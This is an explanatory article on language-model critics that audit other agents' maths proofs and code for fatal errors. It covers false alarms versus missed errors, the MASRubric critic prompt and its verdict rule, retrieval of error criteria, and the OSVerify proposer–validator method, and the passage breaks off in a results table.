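# Language models that check other agents' work for fatal errors, and how their prompts are designed

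## What a critic model does and what counts as a fatal error

A critic is a language model prompted to check another agent's work, such as an answer to a mathematics problem, a proof or a piece of code, and decide whether it contains an error that ruins the result. The model that produced the work is the critic's peer agent. Both may run on the same underlying model, but their prompts give them different roles, and they have different contexts (the text a model can read when it produces its output). Some papers call the critic a verifier or an auditor.

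Developers use critics mainly in multi-agent systems and coding agents. In a multi-agent system, several models with different roles (a solver, a programmer, a summariser) work on one task by passing messages to each other. A coding agent edits and runs programs with little supervision. In both, a model's output often has consequences before a person reads it.

### Why check a message before the final answer

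Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MASRubric*, whose appendix prints a complete critic prompt, write the usual multi-agent arrangement as an update rule. Agent *i* has a role $R_i$ and produces an output $o_i$. Each agent *j* that comes after it keeps a store $K_j$ of the messages it can see. When agent *i* finishes, the system performs

$$K_j \leftarrow K_j \cup \{(R_i, o_i)\}$$

The rule adds agent *i*'s message to the store unchanged, whether or not it is correct, and the next agent builds on it. A plausible mistake at the second step can therefore become a premise at the third and lead to a wrong final answer. Majority voting over final answers is a weak remedy. It brought no consistent gain in the mathematics experiments of Wang and colleagues, probably because a vote cannot undo an error that most of the agents have already adopted.

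The damage an error does depends heavily on how many agents read it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in a question-answering task that requires facts from several documents, and tested six arrangements of agents on three models. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that all agents shared, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. An error in the shared input reaches every agent from the start, unlike one agent's bad message, so the larger figures are closer to a worst case than to the usual effect of a mistake.

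Errors can diminish as work passes between agents, even without a critic. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains in which each agent refined the factual answers of those before it. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, although factual accuracy also slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. But an agent rewriting a descriptive text can leave out a false claim, whereas it can't leave out a wrong number that later steps of a calculation need. The case for a critic is strongest where later work depends on the earlier result, or where many agents will read it.

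### How a critic differs from other checks

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. Anyone can repeat it and get the same result, but it covers only the cases its writer thought of. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compared similar fixed checks with a model auditor. One check traced the numbers in scientific reports back to their source files. It flagged all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with the files, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, the results file and the run log. The model flagged 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a sound reason. The model also made mistakes, whereas the fixed checks flagged no clean item.

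Formal proof checkers, such as Lean and Rocq, accept only proofs in a formal language and verify every inference mechanically. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) expresses this guarantee as a probability. A model has zero chance of producing a proof of a false statement that Rocq accepts, and some chance between 0 and 1 of doing so for a true statement, so a failed attempt does not show whether the statement is true. A critic model's verdict is inconclusive either way, because it can object to a valid step, and its finding no error is only weak evidence that a proof is correct. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) warns that a verifier which fails to break a claim has not certified it, and that a flawed lemma shared by proposer and verifier would pass undetected. Critics are still useful in mathematics because much of the reasoning happens before there is anything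 formal to check. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, argues that agents exploring a problem will inevitably have to use ordinary language at times, and need some way to recognise their own mistakes when they do.

Wang and colleagues used a scoring model, which returns a number, as a point of comparison. It rated three candidate outputs at each step, and the system kept the one with the highest score. Such a score can rank the candidates, but it doesn't show the peer agent where a mistake is, and if all three candidates share the mistake, the system still keeps one of them. A critic can return a verdict with reasons, which the peer agent can use in a revision round, where it receives the findings and produces its output again.

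The closest thing to a critic is a model that reviews its own answer, but Wang and colleagues argue that such a model has no standard beyond the judgement that produced the answer. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word critic for a separate model that starts in a fresh context, can inspect the work and run its own checks, and has no permission to change anything. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, four versions of this review raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points. Asking the agent to check its own work at the end raised it by 0.7 to 6.0 points, depending on the wording and timing. The critic was also a different model from the agents it checked, so the fresh context may not account for the whole difference.

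### Fatal errors and harmless flaws

A fatal error makes the final answer wrong, breaks the proof or makes the code fail. Flaws of style, efficiency or wording are not fatal. Almost any long piece of work has such flaws, so a critic that rejected work because of them would reject almost everything.

A geometry problem from Wang and colleagues shows how small a fatal error can look. The task is to add a border 1 unit wide around a regular nonagon (nine equal sides) with sides of length 2, then find the perimeter of the enlarged shape. The outline has nine straight stretches of length 2, which total 18, and an arc of radius 1 at each corner. The angle of each arc is the nonagon's exterior angle, 2π/9, which is how much the direction turns at the corner. The nine arcs together make one full circle of length 2π, so the perimeter is 18 + 2π, or about 24.3. The solver agent used the interior angle,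 7π/9, and got 18 + 7π, or about 40. The rest of its arithmetic was correct. If the solver had used 2π/9 throughout but called it the interior angle, the mistake would have been harmless because the answer would still have been right.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a security bug in code written by ChatGPT. The task asked for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution tested whether the file's full path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a directory called "/safedir_old". Unlike a misspelt comment, this error is fatal, even though nothing crashes and a quick trial with one permitted file and one from a quite different place would succeed. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) sorts buggy code by observable symptoms, which include incorrect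 output, runtime errors and programs that never stop. This bug belongs under incorrect output.

Which errors count as fatal also depends on what the work has to deliver. If only the answer matters, a critic can check whether the error changes it. In a proof, the argument itself has to hold, because the problem usually states the conclusion in advance. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with PhD-level training mark errors in model-written proofs as fatal or recoverable. Fatal errors invalidate the whole chain of reasoning, while recoverable errors, such as slips of notation, need only a small correction or some extra justification. The experts read each proof to the end. If they had stopped at the first error, they would often have recorded a trivial slip and missed a later fatal error.

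A task description may not settle whether a program is faulty. Dong collected 110 programs that passed the tests shown to the language model that wrote them but failed a hidden set. Auditor models from three families read the programs repeatedly and never flagged 57 of them. Two model raters later judged that in 44 of those 57 cases, the description did not settle what the hidden tests required. That share is only a rough estimate, since models made the judgement after the fact. Still, a critic that works from the description alone cannot be sure that such a program is faulty.

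### False alarms and missed errors

A critic can err by rejecting sound work (a false alarm) or by passing faulty work (a missed error).

| | Critic reports a fatal error | Critic passes the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is sound** | False alarm (a "false negative" if sound work is the positive class, a "false positive" if an error is) | Correct pass |
| **Work contains a fatal error** | Correct catch | Missed error (a "false positive" if sound work is the positive class, a "false negative" if an error is) |

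The papers define "positive" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing their results. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, and Kong and colleagues do the same with valid proofs, so they call a false alarm a "false negative". Sun and Dong count finding an error as the positive result, so they call a false alarm a "false positive". The reported rates also depend on this choice: a critic that passed everything it read would have a true positive rate of 100 per cent under Kong and colleagues' convention and a recall of zero under Dong's.

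Some false alarms come from careful checking. Sun's checker did not accept a valid research proof because one step needed a certain group to be linear, roughly a group of matrices. Specialists in the field take this for granted and leave it unstated, but the general definition does not guarantee it. In a multi-agent system, such an objection adds at least one revision round, and the peer agent may abandon a correct answer in response. If the critic misses an error, the error passes to the next agent, as it would without a critic.

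### Finding more and inventing more

The first large experiments with trained critics already showed the tension between the two errors. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique. Two years later McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and rated critiques of the altered code. The team used these ratings to train CriticGPT.

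CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors paid to review code, who typically spent about fifty minutes on each example. The team also tried it on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, human reviewers agreed in 24 per cent of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers working without a critique marked down only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers to a similar degree.

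CriticGPT also reported trivial complaints and bugs that did not exist, at a much higher rate than human reviewers did. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that the suggestions "are not always correct". The good and bad tendencies went together: the more claims a critique made, the likelier it was to include the real bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more. McAleese and colleagues turned this into an adjustable setting. Their procedure generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

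$$\text{reward score} + \text{length modifier} \times \text{number of highlighted passages}$$

where the reward score estimates how well a human rater would like the critique. A larger modifier favours critiques with more findings, true and false. The team did not know which setting would be best for training.

The trade-off was first seen in these results, but they don't show what critics can do today. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes CriticGPT as a system for simpler tasks that was not suitable for deployment. Its successors are in routine use. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was checking every code change proposed inside the company and more than 100,000 a day from outside it. The trade-off remains, however. Developers can instruct the newer reviewer to report only the most certain and serious faults or as many findings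 as possible, but getting more findings means accepting some that are less certain or less serious.

Trębacz and colleagues also put a price on the choice. For them the value of reporting a finding is

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

If *p* is the probability that the finding is correct, *S* the loss it would prevent, *V* the effort a person needs to verify it and *F* the additional harm from a false alarm, reporting it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). If a bug would waste ten hours, verification takes one and a false alarm wastes two more, the critic should report the bug whenever the chance of being right is above 25 per cent. If *S* is smaller than *V*, the threshold rises above 1 and even a certain finding is not worth reporting, as with the misspelt comment. These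 values vary with the setting. Trębacz and colleagues tolerate an over-sensitive checker while a model is in training, but want far fewer false alarms from one whose comments a programmer has to read.

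## A complete verifier prompt, field by field

MASRubric's critic uses two prompt templates, one for mathematics and one for code. Each is a fixed text with blanks that the system fills in before every check. *AgentDropoutV2* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same paper, called the critic a rectifier, but its templates had the same three rules and five output fields.

The system runs the template separately for each criterion it retrieves for a message, up to five times for mathematics and three for code. In each run, the critic checks for one kind of error and gives one flaw verdict. In the main experiments, the critic was Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that also played the agents under review. Wang and colleagues set its temperature to 0, so it always chose the most likely next token, and turned off its thinking mode, in which it would write out its reasoning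 before answering. The critic can therefore reason only in the output fields before it reaches a verdict.

### What the critic receives

Each template begins by giving the critic a role, "Objective Logic Auditor" for mathematics or "Senior Code Auditor and Architect" for code. The critic must then decide whether a particular peer agent has made a fatal error in a stated area of concern. The four blanks hold the task, the peer agent's role, its output and the area of concern.

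The critic can tell from the role what sort of output to expect. A programmer's message should contain code, for instance, even if the task is a mathematics problem. Wang and colleagues spell this out in a separate prompt, written for the stronger model that extracts criteria from failed runs. The prompt instructs that model not to penalise an agent for writing code instead of a derivation if the agent's role calls for code. The critic's templates include the role but not this instruction.

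In the notation of the update rule for messages, the check of output $o_i$ against criterion $I_k$ is

$$(v_k, r_k) = \Phi(o_i \mid x_i, R_i, I_k)$$

where $\Phi$ is the critic model, $x_i$ the peer agent's input, $R_i$ its role, $v_k$ the verdict (1 for flawed, 0 for not flawed) and $r_k$ the reasons. The correct answer is not among the inputs, since nobody has it when the system is in use. The store $K_i$ of messages from other agents is missing too. If the peer agent copied a wrong number from an earlier message, the critic may see the number without its source.

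The area of concern is less specific than the formula suggests. Each criterion has a name, a definition of the error and a condition under which the error tends to arise. *AgentDropoutV2* describes the critic as testing the output against the definition, but its templates fill the blank with only the condition. One stored criterion covers manipulations of square roots that lead to contradictions about divisibility or whole numbers, but its condition mentions only that the agent is manipulating such expressions. The critic is given a place to look and has to work out what might have gone wrong there. For the general-purpose mathematics criterion, the condition is merely that the agent is reasoning, deriving or calculating, which doesn't identify any error.

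### Three rules against false alarms

Under the **presumption of validity**, the critic must assume that the work is correct unless it finds "irrefutable evidence" of a fatal flaw. The code template lists syntax errors, logic bugs and interface violations, such as a function that takes its arguments in the wrong order, as fatal flaws. The rule is meant to counter a bias found by Jin and Chen, that models often judge correct code to be faulty. Neither template defines "irrefutable". A critic that took the word literally would pass many real errors, because an argument in ordinary language can seldom rule out every doubt.

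Under the **"actionability" test**, an alleged error counts as a flaw only if the critic offers a specific correction. In mathematics this can be a formula, a step or a value, and in code a changed line, repaired logic or a different parameter. The test is meant to stop complaints like "the derivation lacks rigour", which are easy to make about almost any solution and hard to act on. It also gives the peer agent something definite to do in a revision round.

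The **"impact" test** is meant to stop the critic from treating harmless flaws, such as poor style, as fatal errors. In mathematics, the critic must accept imperfect phrasing if the final answer is still correct. In code, it must accept inefficient, wordy or unconventional programs if they run correctly and return the right result.

All three rules push the critic towards passing the work. Neither template has a rule against missed errors, such as an instruction to recalculate every number before accepting it. Wang and colleagues rely on the retrieved criteria to point the critic to likely errors.

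### Five fields and one verdict

The critic must reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. The fields have a fixed order, from the evidence to the verdict:

| Field | Mathematics template | Code template |
|---|---|---|
| `evidence_quote` | The faulty passage, word for word | The faulty snippet, word for word |
| `analysis` | Why the passage is wrong in the area of concern, judged by its logic | Why the snippet is wrong in the area of concern, judged by bugs and crashes |
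| `suggestion` | A definite correction, such as a formula to apply | A definite change, such as a different index or a missing import |
| `impact_assessment` | YES or NO, with a short reason: would the correction change the final answer or core conclusion? | YES or NO, with a short reason: would the correction cure a runtime error, an endless loop or a wrong output? |
| `is_flawed` | True or false | True or false |

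If the work is valid, the critic writes "N/A" in the first three fields. The verdict comes last because a language model generates each piece of text based on what comes before it. This order lets the critic base its verdict on the quote, the fix and the predicted effect, instead of using them only to justify a verdict it has already given.

The final field follows a logical rule. Let *C* stand for "the suggested fix is concrete" and *I* for "the impact assessment is YES". Then

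$$\text{is\_flawed} = C \land I$$

where ∧ means "and". Of the four possible combinations, only one leads to a flaw verdict:

| Concrete fix? | Impact | `is_flawed` | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | YES | True | A wrong loop limit, with the right limit supplied |
| Yes | NO | False | A slow program, with a faster method supplied |
| No | YES | False | A suspicious result that the critic cannot correct |
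| No | NO | False | Sound work, or a vague complaint about wording |

The critic is supposed to simulate its correction, but a vague fix gives it nothing definite to simulate. If it still answers YES, that can only mean it judged the answer to be wrong.

The formula does not use the evidence quote or the analysis. A critic could therefore misquote the output, or quote a harmless line, and still meet both conditions for a flaw verdict. The quote can affect the verdict only through what the critic writes after it.

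The two templates also differ in what a YES means. In mathematics, it means the critic predicts that a correction would change the answer, whether or not the new answer is right. A wrong correction to sound work therefore passes the test, and so does correcting only one of two sign errors that cancel out, which turns a right answer into a wrong one. The code template is stricter because the critic must predict that the correction would remove a particular defect.

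A case in *AgentDropoutV2* shows how a solver can adopt a wrong correction. The task was to count the real values of *x* for which $\sqrt{120-\sqrt{x}}$ is an integer. There are 11, one for each integer from 0 to 10. The solver agent left out zero and answered 10. The critic correctly suggested including zero, but it also suggested allowing any integer, including negative ones. Both suggestions were concrete and pointed to a different answer. The solver adopted the broader one and answered 21, although a square root is never negative. It reached 11 only after another audit caught the new mistake.

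### A constructed example

The following example is constructed and does not come from the paper. The task is to write a function that returns the largest sum of *k* consecutive numbers in a list *a*. The peer agent, in the role of programmer, produces this:

```python
def largest_sum(a, k):
    best = sum(a[:k])
    for i in range(len(a) - k):
        best = max(best, sum(a[i:i + k]))
    return best
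```

The variable `i` marks where each stretch of *k* numbers begins, counting from 0. For *a* = [1, 2, 9] and *k* = 2, the stretches start at positions 0 and 1. But `range(len(a) - k)` is `range(1)`, which contains only 0, so the function adds 1 and 2, never reaches 2 and 9, and returns 3 instead of 11. With `range(len(a) - k + 1)`, the loop covers both stretches.

Suppose the area of concern is "when the code visits every stretch of a fixed length in a list". The table below gives a complete audit of the faulty function, followed by an audit of a version with the correct loop limit. The corrected version is still slow because it adds up all *k* numbers again for every stretch.

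| Field | Faulty version | Correct but slow version |
|---|---|---|
| `evidence_quote` | `for i in range(len(a) - k):` | `sum(a[i:i + k])` |
| `analysis` | The loop stops one position early and never checks the last stretch. | Neighbouring stretches share *k* − 1 numbers, but the program adds them up again each time. |
| `suggestion` | Change `range(len(a) - k)` to `range(len(a) - k + 1)`. | Keep a running total. When moving one place along, subtract `a[i]` and add `a[i + k]`. |
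| `impact_assessment` | YES. For [1, 2, 9] and *k* = 2, the output changes from 3 to 11, which is correct. | NO. The output is 11 before and after the change. Only the running time differs. |
| `is_flawed` | True | False |

The suggestion for the slow version is concrete and would improve the program, but the verdict is false because *I* is false. A critic that followed the template exactly might consider the slow version valid from the start and write "N/A" in the first three fields, but the verdict would still be false.

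The audit of the faulty version depends on the critic choosing a good input. For *a* = [9, 2, 1] and *k* = 2, the largest sum is in the first stretch, and the faulty function correctly returns 11. A critic that simulated the fix on this list would see no change and could answer NO. The code template does not require the critic to search for an input on which the program fails, or to name the input it used. The critic also traces the program by reasoning, without running it, which is easy with three numbers and much harder with a long program.

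Slowness is not always harmless. With a million numbers and *k* = 500,000, the slow version needs about 250 billion additions, while a running total needs about 1.5 million additions and subtractions. If the task has a time limit, the slow program fails. The code template covers endless loops but not programs that finish too late, and it excuses inefficiency if the result is right. A critic could still treat exceeding the limit as a failure to run correctly, but only if the task description includes the limit.

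### How closely a critic follows the rules

The critic itself applies the verdict rule when it fills in the last field, and it can break the rule. Wang and colleagues print the audits of the nonagon problem, in which the solver used the interior angle for the rounded corners and got 18 + 7π instead of 18 + 2π. In the first audit, the critic gave a flaw verdict on all five criteria. Most of the evidence it gave was paraphrase, such as a remark that the solver discusses rounded corners, although the printed version may be condensed. Its suggestions were vague. One was "Re-evaluate the angle used for every rounded corner", which doesn't name the correct angle. Another was to tie the arcs to the nonagon's angle, which could mean either the wrong angle or the right one.

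None of these suggestions contains a formula, step or value that would correct the answer, so under the actionability test the verdicts should have been false. But the work was wrong, and with five false verdicts the system would have passed 18 + 7π on to the other agents. The solver had to revise because the critic broke the rule.

After the vague feedback, the solver argued at greater length for the interior angle and again answered 18 + 7π. In the second audit, the critic followed the template, naming the exterior angle, 2π/9, and predicting that the perimeter would change to 18 + 2π. The solver then corrected its answer. The solver needed a concrete fix, but a strict ban on verdicts without one would have ended the process before the critic found it.

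One problem can't show how often this happens, and the paper's other experiments don't show it either. Wang and colleagues ran ablations, changing one part of the system at a time and measuring accuracy again. They varied the number of revision rounds, the number of criteria, the method of selecting criteria, the removal of near-duplicates, and the share of criteria that an output had to pass. They did not remove or reorder the prompt's rules and fields one by one. The benchmark gains were measured for MASRubric as a whole, so they don't show whether any one part of the prompt, such as the impact test, helps.

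One ablation bears indirectly on the presumption of validity. In mathematics, average accuracy was lower when a single flaw verdict triggered a revision than under the default setting, which required an output to pass 60 per cent of its checks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "occasional overeager judgments" by the critic. If they are right, the critic raised false alarms despite three rules designed to prevent them.

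### Errors that the logic excludes

Even a critic that followed the template perfectly would let some errors through, including those with no known fix. Suppose a solver calculates a probability of 1.2. The evidence of an error is irrefutable, because no probability can be greater than 1. But if the critic can't work out the correct value or find the faulty step, *C* is false and the answer passes. The mathematics template provides for this case by having the critic write "N/A" under `suggestion` if no fix is possible. The code template allows "N/A" only where no fix is needed, but its actionability test also lets errors with no known fix pass.

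This exclusion gives up part of the advantage of checking over solving. It is often easier to see that an answer must be wrong, as with the probability of 1.2, than to find the right one. A critic that must supply the correction has to solve at least part of the problem itself. It is most likely to fail on the hard problems where the solver makes the most mistakes, particularly if it runs on the same model as the solver.

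The logic also excludes faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer. The impact test in the mathematics template mentions only imperfect phrasing, but under the verdict rule, *I* is false for any error whose correction leaves the answer unchanged. In an example from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a solver finds *x* = −5 where the correct value is 5, but the question asks for |*x*|, the size of *x* without its sign, so the answer is still right. The error is harmless to a user who wants only |*x*|, but in a multi-agent system, another agent may read the same message and use *x* = −5 in its own calculation.

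Such cases can be common. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), graduate students in mathematics examined solutions to competition problems by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Of 117 solutions with a correct final answer, only 49.6 per cent had sound reasoning throughout. A critic that applied the impact test exactly would have had to pass nearly all the flawed ones too. Newer models may do better. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only by faulty reasoning. On these questions, 12 of o4-mini's 25 correct answers had faulty reasoning, compared with only 4 of GPT-5's 29.

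For proofs, the exclusion defeats the purpose of the check. Repairing a broken step leaves the conclusion unchanged, so a critic that looks only at the conclusion has to answer NO. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses the opposite rule in its audit prompt. The critic must mark a solution as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, even if the final answer is correct, and must identify the earliest such step. The solution with *x* = −5 would fail under that rule. Many solutions that skip an obvious step would also fail, because the prompt counts skipped steps as flaws.

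## Stating the area of concern

A critic's rules define a fatal error, and its area of concern specifies where to look for one. Without an area of concern, a critic asked "Is this correct?" has to search the whole work for anything that might be wrong and judge whatever it finds. A prompt that names a risk, such as using a polygon's interior angle where the exterior angle belongs, narrows this search. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on the difference between these two kinds of prompt, citing earlier evidence that language models often fail to find a reasoning error but can correct it once they are told where it is.

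Another reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the risks change from step to step. A counting argument can include the same case twice, and a loop can stop one iteration early. A single checklist for every message either leaves out such risks or makes the critic check for many that don't apply.

However, a person or a model has to identify the risks to check for. A human expert can list them for each field, but the list will contain only failures the expert expects. Wang and colleagues collect risks from their system's past failures. Nie and colleagues have a model read the new work and suggest what might be wrong with it.

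### Criteria from past failures

MASRubric stores each risk as a criterion with four parts:

$$C = (n, d, a, s)$$

Here *n* is a name, *d* a diagnostic definition, *a* an applicability condition and *s* an inspection directive. Wang and colleagues print one criterion from their mathematics bank as an example:

| Part | What it holds | Percentage-coverage criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A label for the error | `COVERAGE_PERCENTAGE_MISUNDERSTANDING` |
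| Diagnostic definition | The misconception behind the error | Confusion about "the interaction between percentage coverage and total cost", which makes the amount paid without insurance wrong |
| Applicability condition | The situation in which the error tends to arise | "When the problem involves percentage coverage of costs" and asks for the resulting savings |
| Inspection directive | What the critic should check | "Check if the total procedure cost was considered correctly before applying the percentage" |

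Suppose a medical procedure has two parts, costing $1,200 and $800, and insurance covers 80 per cent of the total, so the patient saves $1,600. A solver that applied the percentage only to the first part would get $960. The directive would point the critic to this faulty step, but it doesn't give the correct total, so the critic still has to work out whether the solver "considered" the cost correctly.

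When the critic judges a message, its prompt contains the applicability condition and the inspection directive but not the definition. The condition specifies when the risk arises, and the directive specifies what to check, which the templates in *AgentDropoutV2* leave out.

To build the mathematics bank, Wang and colleagues ran their multi-agent system on 2,000 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 2,000 from AQuA, a collection of algebra word problems. They kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then read each agent's output in those runs alongside the reference solution, as a "miner". They prompted it to read the entire output instead of stopping at the first error, and to report fewer than five errors. An agent in a failed run contributed nothing to the bank if its own work was sound.

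The miner had to generalize each mistake so that it could apply to other problems. The prompt asked for the misconception behind the error, not just the wrong formula. It also asked for a condition that described the situation without assuming the error had already occurred, such as "when the agent attempts to" do something. The printed prompt asked for an example of the error and the logic of its correction, but not for an inspection directive. Wang and colleagues don't explain how the example and logic became directives.

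The reference solutions are not used after this stage. Each criterion describes a kind of error, not a correct answer, so the critic can apply it to a problem that nobody has solved yet.

Failed runs repeat the same mistakes, so the system compares each new criterion with those already in the bank. An embedding model converts the criterion's definition and condition into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system finds the 20 most similar stored criteria, and another model, GPT-4.1-mini, decides whether the new one describes a distinct error. This process left 2,000 criteria for mathematics and 2,545 for code. Without it, average accuracy in mathematics was 52.32 per cent instead of 53.69. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to near-copies of one criterion, which can fill several places in an audit that uses only a few criteria.

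### Choosing criteria for a message

When a peer agent produces a message, the critic first lists keywords for the situation and for what the agent is doing. The embedding model converts the keywords into a vector, and the system retrieves the 20 criteria whose applicability conditions match it most closely. The system searches the conditions rather than the definitions because the critic hasn't yet determined whether the message contains an error, and the search only needs to find mistakes that are likely in that situation.

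The critic then reads the name, definition and condition of each candidate, together with the message and the agent's role and input. It keeps at most five criteria for mathematics or three for code. In mathematics it chose 2.9 criteria per message on average, and all five for only 8 per cent of messages. The system repeats the selection after every revision, so the named risks can change as the work changes. For example, two of the five criteria were different in the second audit of the nonagon problem.

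The critic's choice of criteria varies with the type of problem. Wang and colleagues list the ten criteria the critic used most often on each benchmark and measure the overlap between the lists. Judging by their figures, GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, shared six of its ten with AQuA but only one with the easier half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. The team collected the failures from a system running on Qwen3-8B, but the same criteria also raised the average accuracy of a system running on the larger Qwen3-14B from 52.56 to 56.29 per cent.

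### How much the choice of criteria matters

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing criteria on nine mathematics benchmarks. Their averages give each benchmark equal weight, although GSM8K has 1,319 problems and the two sets from AIME, an American competition, have 30 each. The last column of the table therefore shows the total number of correct answers across all 3,048 problems, calculated from the published percentages.

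| Criteria in each audit | Average accuracy (%) | Correct answers out of 3,048 |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 50.86 | 2,223 |
| One generic criterion | 52.35 | 2,234 |
| One to five random criteria | 51.65 | 2,254 |
| Up to three retrieved criteria | 52.55 | 2,251 |
| Up to five retrieved criteria (default) | 53.69 | 2,268 |
| Up to seven retrieved criteria | 51.39 | 2,224 |

The default setting scores highest on both measures, which supports matching the concern to the message. But the margins are small. The default beat the generic criterion by three answers on AIME 2025, which is enough to raise the nine-benchmark average by 1.1 points. The solvers' outputs also vary from run to run, and Wang and colleagues report no margin of error. The generic criterion has a higher average than the random one but fewer correct answers in total, so their ranking depends on the measure.

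The generic criterion is a stronger baseline than a bare "Is this correct?" It applies to any mathematical reasoning and has the critic look for invented theorems, gaps in logic, neglected boundary cases and faulty arithmetic. But it has only one check per message, while the retrieved criteria have about three, so comparing it with the default changes both the content and the number of the concerns. The random criteria are a better control for the number of checks, and the retrieved ones beat them by 14 answers out of 3,048.

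Wang and colleagues suggest that allowing seven criteria worked less well than allowing five because the extra ones overloaded the model with less relevant constraints. This may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. The critic rarely selected five criteria when five was the limit, so raising the limit should have affected few messages, unless it also encouraged the critic to select more criteria in general. Some of the difference is probably due to chance.

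Checking for named concerns also uses more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On the mathematics benchmarks, the system used 76 million tokens without an audit, 162 million with the generic criterion and 201 million with retrieved criteria.

A model can also write new criteria for each problem instead of using stored ones. In one comparison, a model did this without seeing a reference answer. In a system that chose the next agent as it went along, average accuracy was 51.94 per cent with the new criteria and 53.69 per cent with the stored ones. In a system with a fixed order of agents, accuracy fell from 51.15 per cent without an audit to 49.74 per cent with the new criteria. The model had to predict what a good answer would need, whereas a model that reads the answer can suggest a specific error in it.

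### Proposing errors and then checking them

OSVerify, the method of Nie and colleagues, uses separate model calls for an error proposer, which searches the solution and lists alleged errors, and an error validator, which then checks them one at a time. Both can run on the same underlying model, but the proposer can list even doubtful errors because the validator will check each one before it counts as an error.

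The proposer starts with the complete solution. A model then chooses a suitable boundary and splits the text into two consecutive parts, not necessarily equal in length, each of which it can split again. Splitting stops when a part is too simple to divide or has reached the maximum depth, normally two rounds. A long proof therefore yields up to seven pieces to check: the whole proof, its two parts and the four smaller parts within them. Reading the whole proof can show that it answers the wrong question, and an invalid step is easier to notice in one of the smaller parts.

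The proposer concentrates on one piece at a time but receives the problem and the full solution, because a step that an earlier paragraph justified can look unjustified in isolation. For each piece, it returns any number of alleged errors, including none, and explains how each would invalidate the solution. The system then merges identical allegations. On one benchmark of 200 solutions, 672 allegations remained, or about three per solution.

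The validator reads the problem, the full solution and one alleged error, and gives one of three labels:

- **NOT-REAL** means that the allegation is wrong, for example because it misreads the proof.
- **MINOR** means that the error exists but does not invalidate the solution.
- **SUBSTANTIAL** means that the error is a valid reason to reject the solution.

The validator answers 16 times for each alleged error, with some randomness, and the share of SUBSTANTIAL answers estimates the probability of that label. If $\mathcal{G}(x,y)$ is the set of errors alleged in solution *y* to problem *x*, the solution's rejection score is

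$$s(x,y) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{G}(x,y)} P(\text{SUBSTANTIAL} \mid x, y, e)$$

The score is the largest share of SUBSTANTIAL answers given to any one alleged error, and the system rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Taking the maximum makes sense because a single fatal error is enough to ruin a proof. If three alleged errors receive 0, 2 and 13 SUBSTANTIAL answers out of 16, the score is 13/16, or about 0.81. An average would be only 0.31, so two harmless or imaginary errors would hide the serious one.

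Under the same rule, a longer list of allegations makes the system more likely to reject a sound proof. If seven false allegations each had an independent 1 per cent chance of passing the threshold, the system would reject the proof about 7 per cent of the time. OSVerify therefore depends on a validator that dismisses almost every false allegation.

### What the separation achieves

Nie and colleagues first tested their basic assumption on FirstProof-Eval, a set of solutions to research-level mathematics problems. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific alleged errors.

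The two figures are not directly comparable, however. The first covers 94 solutions that people labelled for validity. The second covers individual allegations that a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled. Some allegations may be easier to judge than a research proof, and the second figure doesn't count fatal errors that the proposer never mentioned.

A test on whole solutions is more informative because it includes the proposer's failures. Nie and colleagues compared the validator with voting, in which gpt-oss-120b judged the complete solution 16 times and the share of rejections served as the score. They also trained a version of the validator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for distinguishing substantial errors from minor and imaginary ones. The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions that each method rejected while wrongly rejecting no more than 5 per cent of valid ones.

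| Benchmark | Invalid / valid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 58 / 50 | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
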